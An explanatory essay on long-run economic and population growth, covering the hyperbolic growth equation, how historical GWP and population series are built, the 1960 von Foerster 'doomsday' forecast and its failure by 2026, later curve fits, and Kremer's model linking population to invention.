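# Hyperbolic growth and the long-run path of technology

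## What exponential and hyperbolic growth are, and how the past is measured

The human economy has grown, with setbacks, for some twelve thousand years, and on average it has grown faster as it became larger. Researchers who study this whole period usually measure the economy's size by gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. David Roodman, who studied the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the last doubling took nineteen years, while the earliest must have taken millennia. Researchers disagree about what kind of curve joins the 10,000 BCE and 2019 figures and where it leads, and much of the disagreement is about one short equation and the quality of the estimates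 for the distant past.

### The growth equation

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. At a steady rate, dividing 69 by the percentage gives the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 1% a year doubles every 69 years and one growing at 3% doubles every 23. (The 69 is the natural logarithm of 2, times 100. It assumes that growth compounds continuously, as do the other figures here; compounding once a year adds about four months.)

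Growth at a constant rate is exponential growth, and its peculiarity is that size makes no difference to it. If two towns each grow at 1% a year, the two counted together also grow at 1%. That would be odd if the people in them affected one another, by copying each other's inventions, say, or by competing for the same land. A more general equation lets size matter:

g = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the population or economy, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When B is zero, y^B is always 1, so g equals s and growth is exponential. When B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. When B is 0.55, doubling the size raises the growth rate by about 46%. When B is negative, the growth rate falls as size increases.

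Any B above zero has a strange consequence, which a change of variable makes easy to see. The amount added each year is the growth rate times the size, or s·y^(1+B). Now follow y^(−B) instead of y. A line of calculus shows that this new quantity falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. It therefore goes down in a straight line and hits zero on a definite date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, gives the waiting time as y₀^(−B)/(s·B), where y₀ is the starting size. Since s·y₀^B is just the current growth rate, the expression shortens to

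years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

This is called hyperbolic growth, and the date at which y becomes infinite is its finite-time singularity. If T is that date and t is the present date, the full solution is y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B). The singularity is a property of the equation, and nobody expects the number of people or goods to become infinite.

Suppose a quantity grows at 1% a year and B is 1. The singularity is 1/(1 × 0.01) = 100 years away. The first doubling takes 50 years. By then the growth rate is 2%, so the next doubling takes 25 years, and the one after that takes 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into a century because each takes half as long as the last. For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last, or about 68% as long when B = 0.55.

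| Starting growth rate | B | First three doublings (years) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 69, 69, 69 | never |
| 1% | 1 | 50, 25, 12.5 | after 100 years |
| 3% | 0 | 23, 23, 23 | never |
| 3% | 0.55 | 19, 13, 9 | after 61 years |

The last row is close to the real case, since 0.55 is the exponent that Roodman prefers for GWP since 10,000 BCE and 3% is near the recent growth of the world economy. Growth on that path reaches 30% a year, the level that economists writing about AI call explosive, when output is about 66 times its starting level and the singularity is only about six years away. In the first nineteen years, the hyperbolic economy doubles, while an exponential one that starts at the same 3% grows by 78%. A few bad recessions could hide a gap of that size, so a couple of decades of data are rarely enough to tell which curve an economy is on.

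If s and B are fixed and B is above zero, the growth rate cannot fall while y is still rising. A lasting slowdown in a growing economy is therefore evidence that the equation no longer holds, or at least that its constants have changed. This is why the formula doesn't work as a countdown that can be reset whenever growth changes, for example from 61 years to 91 if growth slips from 3% to 2%.

Even a long record of acceleration does not by itself imply a singularity, because not every accelerating curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Superexponential growth is any growth whose rate rises over time, and hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the rate rises as a power of size. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of size, the result is an exponential of an exponential, which climbs extremely fast but stays finite at every date. Roodman points out that a 1988 model of population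 and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee behaves this way.

### What the curves look like on a graph

On ordinary axes, exponential and hyperbolic growth look much the same over a long enough span. Both curves stay nearly flat and then rise steeply. Economic history is usually drawn as this "hockey stick", but the shape doesn't show which of the two kinds of growth occurred.

A logarithmic vertical axis makes it easier to tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. Equal multiplications take up equal space on it, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, while hyperbolic growth bends upwards and becomes vertical at the singularity. Gross world product (GWP) since 10,000 BCE bends upwards, and no straight line comes close to fitting it.

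A hyperbola plots as a straight line only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too, with time counted backwards from the singularity. The slope of that line depends only on B. An exponential curve flattens out on the same axes. Roodman's chart counts back from 2047, the median date of infinity in his model, and spaces 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date evenly along the bottom. On this chart, the GWP figures lie close to a straight line.

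These double-logarithmic charts have two weaknesses. They squeeze remote millennia into little space, which makes the agricultural and industrial revolutions look small. Whoever draws the chart also has to choose the singularity date beforehand, and that choice affects the result. The physicist Victor Yakovenko gives an example in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had fitted curves to the same population data using singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got powers (1/B) of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

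Yakovenko prefers to plot 1 divided by the population against ordinary time, which doesn't require knowing the singularity date in advance. When B is 1, this inverse is the quantity y^(−B), which falls in a straight line, as derived above. In the worked example, a population that starts at 1 has an inverse of 0.5 after 50 years, 0.25 after 75 and 0 after 100. These points lie on one line, and the singularity is the date when the line reaches zero. The inverse of an exponential falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Departures from hyperbolic growth are also easy to see, because slower growth puts the points above the line, as has happened with world population since about 2000. The method depends on B being 1. If B is 0.55, the plain inverse curves even when growth is perfectly hyperbolic, and y^(−0.55) must be plotted instead to get a straight line.

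### Two meanings of "tipping point"

On a hyperbola, the same s and B apply in every year and the growth rate climbs smoothly, so no year marks a break with the one before. Discussions of long-run growth often treat the singularity as a tipping point, but the term is more useful for a threshold after which growth shifts to a lasting, faster regime. Crossing such a threshold means that s or B, or the form of the equation, has changed.

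A tipping point and a singularity can each occur without the other. Newberry's (2023) survey of the long-run datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, gives typical population growth of about 0.1% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1750 and about 1% since. If both rates were constant, there was a tipping point, with the doubling time falling from roughly 700 years to 70, but no singularity. Yakovenko describes a case with both. He fits one accelerating curve to population before about 1700 and a faster one afterwards, and the switch brings the singularity forward from the year 3130 to 2030.

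The two ideas are loosely connected. Because no real quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbola that fits the past must stop fitting before its singularity. Johansen and Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, conclude that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The mathematics does not determine the direction of that change, which for population was towards slower growth.

### How the historical series are built

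Nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BCE. Population records exist for a few places and periods. Chinese officials kept population registers for more than two thousand years to assess taxes, and fragments of census returns survive from Roman Egypt. Elsewhere, historians work backwards from later counts or estimate how many people a given kind of farming could have fed. Newberry calls the general method "educated guess-work".

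Much of this work draws on a single book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Later compilers, including the makers of HYDE, adopted many of its figures. HYDE is a Dutch database that reconstructs population and land use for environmental research. In *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) explain that they built it from United Nations figures from 1950 onward and, for earlier years, mostly from McEvedy and Jones, Massimo Livi-Bacci and Angus Maddison. Their estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4.4 million people, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million.

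The population series that most readers now find online combines several such sources. Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) uses HYDE up to 1799, the statistics group Gapminder from 1800 to 1949, and the United Nations after that. Our World in Data warns that there may be breaks where the sources join. The join at 1800 falls in the middle of the industrial revolution, when a change in the pace of growth matters most to the argument.

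The starting point for measuring past output is the work of Maddison, an economic historian who spent decades estimating income per person for every region of the world, in "international" dollars that adjust for price differences between countries. His estimates go back to the year 1, but cover only a handful of dates before 1820. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, acknowledged that the estimates for those early centuries involved more conjecture. Some of his evidence was indirect, such as the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000. In western Europe, that share rose from almost nothing in the year 1000 to 10.6% in 1800, which suggests that farmers were producing a growing surplus. In China it rose only from 3% to 3.8%. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) still uses Maddison's own database for years before 1820. For later years, it uses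 World Bank figures from 1990 onward and extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues his work.

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (1998), by the economist Brad De Long, carries the series back to one million BCE. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relation to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. His preferred series also multiplies growth since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that did not exist then, though he published a version without this step.

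Roodman rejects both moves. He argues that the relation comes from a period when people were escaping subsistence, so it is a poor guide to a period when they were stuck there. He adds that new goods appeared before 1800 too. He assumes an income of $400 per person per year in 10,000 BCE, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and interpolates from there to Maddison's estimates. The $1.6 billion at the start of his series is therefore 4 million people times $400.

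The argument for assuming a subsistence income is that, in a Malthusian economy, population grows to absorb any extra output, so income per person stays near the minimum. De Long points out that well-fed European settlers in the Americas multiplied at about 2.5% a year, whereas world population grew at only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Scarcity of food is the most likely reason for the slower growth. Skeletons are also evidence of scarce food, since men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today.

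If incomes barely moved, almost all growth in output came from population growth. Maddison estimates income per person at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. From 10,000 BCE to 1500, income rose by about two fifths while population rose roughly a hundredfold. Connections' *A. Maddison*, a review of one of his later books, questions the low starting point, citing evidence that unskilled wages before 1800 were generally far above his subsistence level. The level of income matters less for the shape of the curve, because GWP would track population just as closely if income were higher but equally flat. A study of GWP before 1800 is therefore largely a study of population, and any errors in the population figures carry over into it.

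### Four views of the record

The first view is that a single hyperbolic curve describes growth from prehistory onwards, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as fluctuations around it. Roodman's model of GWP is the most developed form of this view. The second is that history consists of a few separate growth modes, each with its own roughly constant rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, identifies these modes as hunting, farming and industry. The third is that growth accelerated for a very long time but stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, as birth rates fell and incomes in the richest countries settled into steady growth. The fourth is that the acceleration did stop, but AI could restart it by supplying the additional minds that population growth no longer supplies.

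## The 1960 doomsday equation and what happened by November 2026

The first strong case for a single hyperbolic curve concerned population, not output. In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues from the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted one equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and extended it until the population became infinite, on the date in the title.

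The predicted day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). But the equation stayed within about 12% of the actual population for forty years, and researchers are still fitting modified versions of it.

### People as a coalition

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with the growth rate of a population, which is its birth rate minus its death rate. If food is unlimited and nothing else limits growth, the rate stays constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers the rate, because more animals compete for the same food and predators find them more easily. The simplest model subtracts an amount proportional to the population from the growth rate, which produces an S-shaped "logistic" curve that levels off at a fixed number. This curve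 fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

Von Foerster and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to argue that humans might be different because they communicate. Creatures that can't communicate well are stuck in a many-sided contest in which one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as one player with nature as its only opponent. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so it may cope better with hazards and even improve its own living conditions. In that case the growth rate should rise with population. Von Foerster's group cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs that people were forming such coalitions.

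This is a suggestion about why growth might accelerate, and a thin one. It doesn't say what a larger coalition does that a smaller one can't, or why the benefit should take the form of more surviving children. (The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a more definite mechanism, in which more people have more ideas.) The authors themselves called their formula tentative and proposed to test it against data. They wrote the growth rate as

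growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. This is the growth equation g = s·y^B with different letters, and B is 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/τ^k

where K is another constant and τ is the number of years left until the singularity. The growth rate at any moment is then simply k/τ.

### The fit to 24 estimates

The authors searched the literature, including almanacs and encyclopaedias, and collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They threw out figures that seemed to be copies of one another, since counting the same guess twice would give it too much weight. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave

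N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99

with the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Since k is 0.99, B is 1.01.

In the solution, N doubles when τ, the time left, shrinks to 2^(−1/k) of its present value, or 0.497 when k is 0.99. The population therefore doubles in 1 − 0.497, or about 0.50, of the time left. (A scanned copy of the article in circulation has 0.445 instead of 0.50, which doesn't agree with the article's formula.) In 1960, with 67 years to go, the doubling time was about 33 years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk 2026) gives doubling times of five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025. Six months is shorter than a pregnancy, so the equation had to fail before 2026, but nobody could tell from the fit how long before.

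To support the date, the authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years if he had known the equation and the population figures up to his own time. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. If the predicted date barely moves as more data come in, that is some evidence that the curve is real. But modern scholars had to reconstruct the population figures for past centuries. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that these figures all come from some kind of statistical regression, and figures that have already been smoothed will tend to lie near a smooth curve.

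Running the equation backwards is a harder test, because the authors used no data from before the year 1. For 10,000 BCE it gives about 16 million people, more than three times HYDE's estimate and well above the top of HYDE's range. The real population must have grown faster over the next ten thousand years than the hyperbola allows. The authors also extrapolated backwards for fun, and the equation gave a population of one, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe existed. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. That is reasonable, but it also means that the equation covers only part of human history.

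### The date and the "peoplo-stat"

The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, as saying "It was a joke." Cohen pointed to the margin of error printed in the 1960 article, which runs from 2021 to 2032 and is too wide to single out Friday, 13 November 2026.

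It is less clear how seriously the authors took the rest. They set out to annoy both sides in the population debate of the time. Optimists expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and the authors agreed, reasoning that it had done so for a hundred generations. Pessimists expected famine, and the authors told them that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

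They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to act on births. They calculated that the birth rate had to fall to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They listed others' proposals, such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and thought any such mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

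Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the article with von Foerster, thinks that people who score it as a prediction have missed the point. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha argues that the larger lesson is that past data are a poor guide to a system that can regulate itself. The article's ending supports the view that von Foerster wanted action more than he expected an infinite population. There is less support in the article for the idea that birth rates would fall without a deliberate effort. Whatever von Foerster and his coauthors believed, others have used the equation as a serious description of the past, so its record matters.

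### How the forecast fared

The table sets the equation's values beside United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | over three times too high |

For the start of 2026 the equation gives about 205 billion.

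Demographers disliked the article from the start. Several replies appeared in *Science* in 1961, and critics complained about the talk of extinction, the lack of a supporting model and what Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, call its "suspicious simplicity". For a while, though, the real population was above the curve. By the table's method, it was about 13% above in 1975, when the mathematician James Serrin returned to the question in *Science* with "Is Doomsday on Target?". It was still about 7% above in 1987, when the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby followed with the accurately titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

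The lead shrank because population growth slowed while the equation required it to speed up. Johansen and Sornette give the years in which the population passed each billion, from which growth rates can be calculated. The population grew at 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, 1.7% between 1974 and 1987, and 1.5% between 1987 and 1999. The equation's rates for the same periods were 1.7%, 2.1% and 3.0%. Its total overtook the actual population in about 1994. The good match around 1990 was partly luck, since by then the real growth rate had been falling for some twenty years while the equation's had kept rising.

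The same comparison explains why accounts differ on when the equation failed. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the forecast held until about 1993, when the population began to fall behind it. That date fits the population totals. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues say the divergence was evident from the late 1970s, which fits the growth rates. The growth rate is the better test, because the equation is defined by a rate that rises with population. By that test, it had failed by the 1980s at the latest.

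A few assessments appeared for the anniversary in the autumn of 2026. In *Science* itself, the economist Javier Birchenall published "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", which, according to Rocha, credits the 1960 article with a real innovation in modelling and with early successes before its eventual failure. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, in which the growth rate depends only on the number of people, but the 1960 article did discuss smaller families at some length. MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. This is almost exactly the cut the article called for, and it happened without the "peoplo-stat" it proposed.

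### Other curves through the same data

Although one forecast failed, a different hyperbola, or one modified to slow growth, might describe the record better. Researchers have tried both.

Johansen and Sornette fitted United Nations figures for the years 0 to 1998. When they left every constant free, they got a singularity in 2078 and a population rising as 1/τ^1.9, so B was about 0.53. Von Foerster and his colleagues had got 2026 and a B of 1.01. Both curves rise steeply towards the present, and it is hard to distinguish an early singularity with a large B from a later one with a small B using the data.

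To narrow the date, Johansen and Sornette added a wave to the curve, with swings that come faster as the singularity approaches. They had seen similar patterns before stock market crashes and in materials about to break. Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its earlier size and moved the best-fit date to 2056. They then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, dropping a few points from either end or adding an estimate for 1999. Seven of the fits gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

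That margin understates the uncertainty, because it measures only how much the date changes when a few data points are added or removed, and it assumes the wave is part of the curve. The wave adds three adjustable constants, so a closer fit to such a short series was to be expected. The second-best solution put the singularity in 2079 and the plain curve put it in 2078, both outside the margin. The eighth version, which used data only up to 1970, gave a significantly different result, so someone using the method in 1970 would have predicted another date.

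Johansen and Sornette knew that the population growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in about 1970. They compared the slowdown to a coin spinning to rest on a table, whose wobble speeds up towards a singularity until friction stops it. On this view, real singularities are always smoothed out, and slower growth is a sign that the transition has begun. They may be right, but if both continued acceleration and a slowdown count as evidence of an approaching singularity, population figures can't do much to test the idea.

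The Russian anthropologist Andrey Korotayev and colleagues accepted that population grew hyperbolically until about 1970 and examined how output grew over the same period. They found that Maddison's figures for gross world product (GWP) from the year 1 to 1973 rise roughly as 1/τ², with a singularity in about 2005. That date also passed without a singularity. Output would rise as 1/τ² if population and income per person each rose as 1/τ, since output is their product. This corresponds to a B of 0.5 in the growth equation, close to the 0.55 that Roodman later preferred for GWP.

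In 2014 Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who trained as a physicist, proposed a "tamed" curve that is nearly hyperbolic in the past and then levels off at about 10 billion people. He and Miroslav Nemčok later argued that population growth had an ancient phase and a present one, with a temporary halt between them. If they are right, a single hyperbola with fixed constants cannot describe the whole of history, because it cannot include such a halt.

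Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also find the halt, with a nearly constant population of about 200 million for over five hundred years around the time of the Roman Empire. They examine growth rates rather than totals. On a hyperbola the growth rate is k/τ, so its inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. They applied this test to 206 population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2024 and found several regimes. Growth was close to exponential from 5500 to 1700 BCE, for example, and again from 1100 to 1680. From about 1680 to 1966 it was hyperbolic, though irregular until 1790, with a singularity at about 2026. This matches von Foerster's date, but the hyperbola holds for less than three centuries rather than two thousand years.

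After 1966 the line reverses and the inverse of the growth rate rises, as if the population were moving away from a singularity in 1919. The population grows in proportion to the number of years since 1919 raised to the power 1.1. This is nearly linear, so the world has added a similar number of people each year for six decades. The population passed four, five and six billion at intervals of 13 and 12 years, which fits this pattern. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues link 1919 to the end of the First World War and the invention of the feedback circuit, and they offer the whole pattern as a model for the growth of AI. However, they fit no data on AI, and a date found by extending a line backwards needn't correspond to any event.

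Their earlier regimes also call for some caution. To calculate growth rates, they first had to merge and smooth scattered estimates, and small errors in the totals become large errors in the rates. The results after 1950 are much more reliable.

### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko combines several of these ideas. In his equation the growth rate has two parts:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

The constant alone would give exponential growth, and the second part alone would give a hyperbola with B equal to 1. The constant dominates when the population is small, which corrects the 1960 equation's error when it is extended back to 10,000 BCE. For the period before 1693, Yakovenko finds that T is 2,800 years, so the early population grew by about 0.036% a year. (His abstract gives 2,080, but this is an error, because his other constants agree only with 2,800.) The two parts became equal in about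 1191, when the population was 390 million.

Yakovenko switches to his faster curve, with a second pair of constants, in 1693, when the population was about 580 million. The growth rate on the fitted curves then jumps from 0.09% a year to 0.39%. He attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that from 1700 to 2000 carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. But Thomas Newcomen's steam engine dates from 1712, and coal can hardly have sped up the growth of the whole world's population before then, though population figures for the seventeenth century are too rough to date a change to within a few decades. The need for a switch is more certain than its cause, and it already takes Yakovenko some way from a single curve.

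To keep the population finite as the faster curve nears its singularity in 2030, he borrows a formula from quantum physics, where two lines that seem about to cross bend away from each other instead. In the years around 2030 it amounts to

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

where t is the year and C is 263 billion person-years. Well before 2030 the 32 hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. At 2030 the first term vanishes, and N reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion. Then the population falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

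The peak in 2030 depends heavily on the choice of formula. The formula is symmetrical about the singularity date, so it puts a peak on that date whatever the data are. The date itself also depends on the formula. Yakovenko explains that the bent curve can match recent data only if the underlying hyperbola lies above them, which pushes the singularity to as early as 2030. His unbent hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for the year 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa proposed a different curve, in which the population levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects it because the yearly increase would then have to peak at the singularity, whereas it peaked decades before 2030. That is a good argument against Kapitsa's curve, but it doesn't establish that the population must peak in 2030.

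The world's population in late 2026, 8.3 billion, already exceeds Yakovenko's predicted maximum of 8.23 billion, more than three years before the predicted date. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, but adding three years of growth at about 70 million a year to the World Bank's 8.06 billion for 2023 also gives a total above his maximum. The excess is small. The predicted growth rate is less accurate, as it was for the 1960 equation. Yakovenko's curve has the population growing by under 0.4% in 2026, but the actual rate is about 0.8%.

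The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak of world population in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko expects later revisions to move that date closer, as earlier ones did, and fertility has kept falling. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that world fertility is probably already below the level at which each generation replaces itself. But a population with many young adults of childbearing age keeps growing for decades after its fertility drops below that level. For the population to peak in 2030, deaths would have to overtake births within four years, and births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year.

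Yakovenko allows that the decline might start a decade or two late and says that such a delay would be minuscule on the scale of human history. This is true for the general claim that the hyperbola has ended, but so short a delay can't reconcile the formula with the United Nations' projection. The formula has the world losing almost a third of its people by 2062, when the United Nations still expects the population to be growing.

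## Why more people would mean faster growth: Kremer's model and its tests

Von Foerster and later researchers fitted hyperbolas to world population, but the curves don't explain why the growth rate rose with the number of people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it by combining two older ideas: technology limits how many people the land can feed, and a larger population contains more inventors. The result is an idea feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas and those ideas let the land feed more people. This loop leads to hyperbolic growth with a B of 1.

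### From ideas to a hyperbola

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Every farmer can rotate crops at the same time, but only one can use a particular plough. Inventing crop rotation takes the same effort whether a village or a continent goes on to use it. So if the population doubles, and each person is as likely as before to invent something, there are twice as many inventions and everyone can use all of them. Doubling the number of ploughs along with the population would only keep the number of ploughs per person the same.

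Kremer starts with an equation for output:

Y = A·P^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is the population and L is the amount of land. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets L to 1. Output per person is then A/P^(1−α), which falls as the population grows because each person has less land to work.

Next comes the Malthusian assumption that population adjusts until income per person equals the subsistence level, m. That gives

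P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

A high estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is about one third. The power is then 3, so doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same income per person. A 1% improvement in technology raises the population by about 3%.

The last ingredient is research. If each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many others there are, and if each invention raises A by a given percentage, then

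growth rate of A = r·P

where r is research productivity per person. The population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = [r/(1−α)]·P

This is the growth equation g = s·y^B with B = 1 and s = r/(1−α). Output follows the same curve because income per person stays at m.

The result applies to any area within which ideas can travel, which in the long run means the world. It doesn't imply that populous countries should grow faster than less populous ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from everywhere else. The model also doesn't have to end in a singularity. If population takes time to grow, technology eventually improves faster than population can keep up, and incomes rise. If richer people have fewer children, population growth then slows.

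### How much depends on the research assumption

The research equation is the least secure of the three, and Kremer also examines a more general one from the economist Charles Jones. In this version the amount added to technology each year is r·P^λ·A^φ. The exponent λ is below 1 if a larger population wastes effort on duplicate inventions, and above 1 if people stimulate one another. The exponent φ measures whether existing technology makes further invention easier or harder. Combining this with the Malthusian equation gives

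B = λ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

The simple model has λ and φ both equal to 1. If each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, φ is 0 and B is about two thirds, so growth is still hyperbolic. With λ at 1 and land's share at one third, B reaches zero only when φ is −2, which means that each doubling of technology cuts each person's yearly contribution to a quarter of what it was. Ideas in a Malthusian economy can therefore become much harder to find without stopping the acceleration.

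The formula also gives a B of 1 if λ is 0 and φ is 4. In that case, the number of people makes no difference to invention, and technology's growth depends only on its existing level. Population figures alone can't distinguish this from Kremer's explanation, but he rejects it on twentieth-century evidence. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, which didn't happen. He concedes that φ might have been 4 until recently and then fallen, but finds that less plausible.

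### The population regressions

To test whether population growth was proportional to population, Kremer divided the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods. Most of his figures come from McEvedy and Jones. His main regression gives

growth rate (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

The coefficient of 0.524 means that an extra billion people went with about half a percentage point of extra growth. Its standard error is only 0.026, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Steady exponential growth would have given a coefficient of zero. The constant is close to zero, as it should be if growth is proportional to population.

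The coefficient hardly changes when he drops the data from before 200 BCE or gives longer periods more weight. Three other sets of population estimates give coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimates B from the data, the result ranges from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he includes the years after 1960. He warns against taking these last estimates too seriously.

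The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the last few centuries, which contain nearly all the variation in growth rates, largely determine it. One way to check the earlier periods is to use Kremer's population figures to calculate the coefficient a hyperbola with B equal to 1 would need to get from the start of each period to its end.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year | Coefficient needed |
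|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BCE | 0.125 to 4 | 0.0004% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 4 to 170 | 0.037% | 2.4 |
| 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.073% | 0.25 |
| 1600–1960 | 545 to 3,019 | 0.48% | 0.42 |

If the model held with fixed constants, every number in the last column would be the same, but the coefficient for the ten millennia before the year 1 is about ten times the one for the sixteen centuries after it. Growth accelerated before the industrial revolution, as Kremer emphasises, but the growth rate only doubled between the second period and the third, although the starting population was forty times larger. A value of B well below 1 would fit that change better. Kremer's tests gave some sign of a break around 200 BCE, which he thought might be due to the settlement of new land or to chance.

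Random errors in the ancient population figures should hide the link between larger populations and faster growth rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes a population look smaller than it was and its later growth look faster. Kremer adds that McEvedy and Jones, if they had any theory in mind, imagined population levelling off between major inventions. That helps his case, but the figures are still educated guesses, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel later criticised the regressions partly for relying on such figures.

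Better data wouldn't settle the cause either, because world population rose together with trade, writing, cities and much else that accumulates, and there is only one world history to study. Kremer acknowledges that certain exponential functions of the calendar year can take population's place in the regression. He needed several societies that had developed in isolation to separate the effect of population from that of everything else that was rising.

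### Five regions cut off by the sea

The end of the ice age supplied something close to that. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, almost ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If population density was about the same everywhere at that point, larger regions started with more people, so under Kremer's model they should have invented faster and become more densely populated. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus crossed the Atlantic.

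| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not given |

(The area of Flinders Island comes from Kremer's text. His table has a figure ten times larger.)

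The technological ranking matches the ranking by area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmania's lacked. The last people on Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

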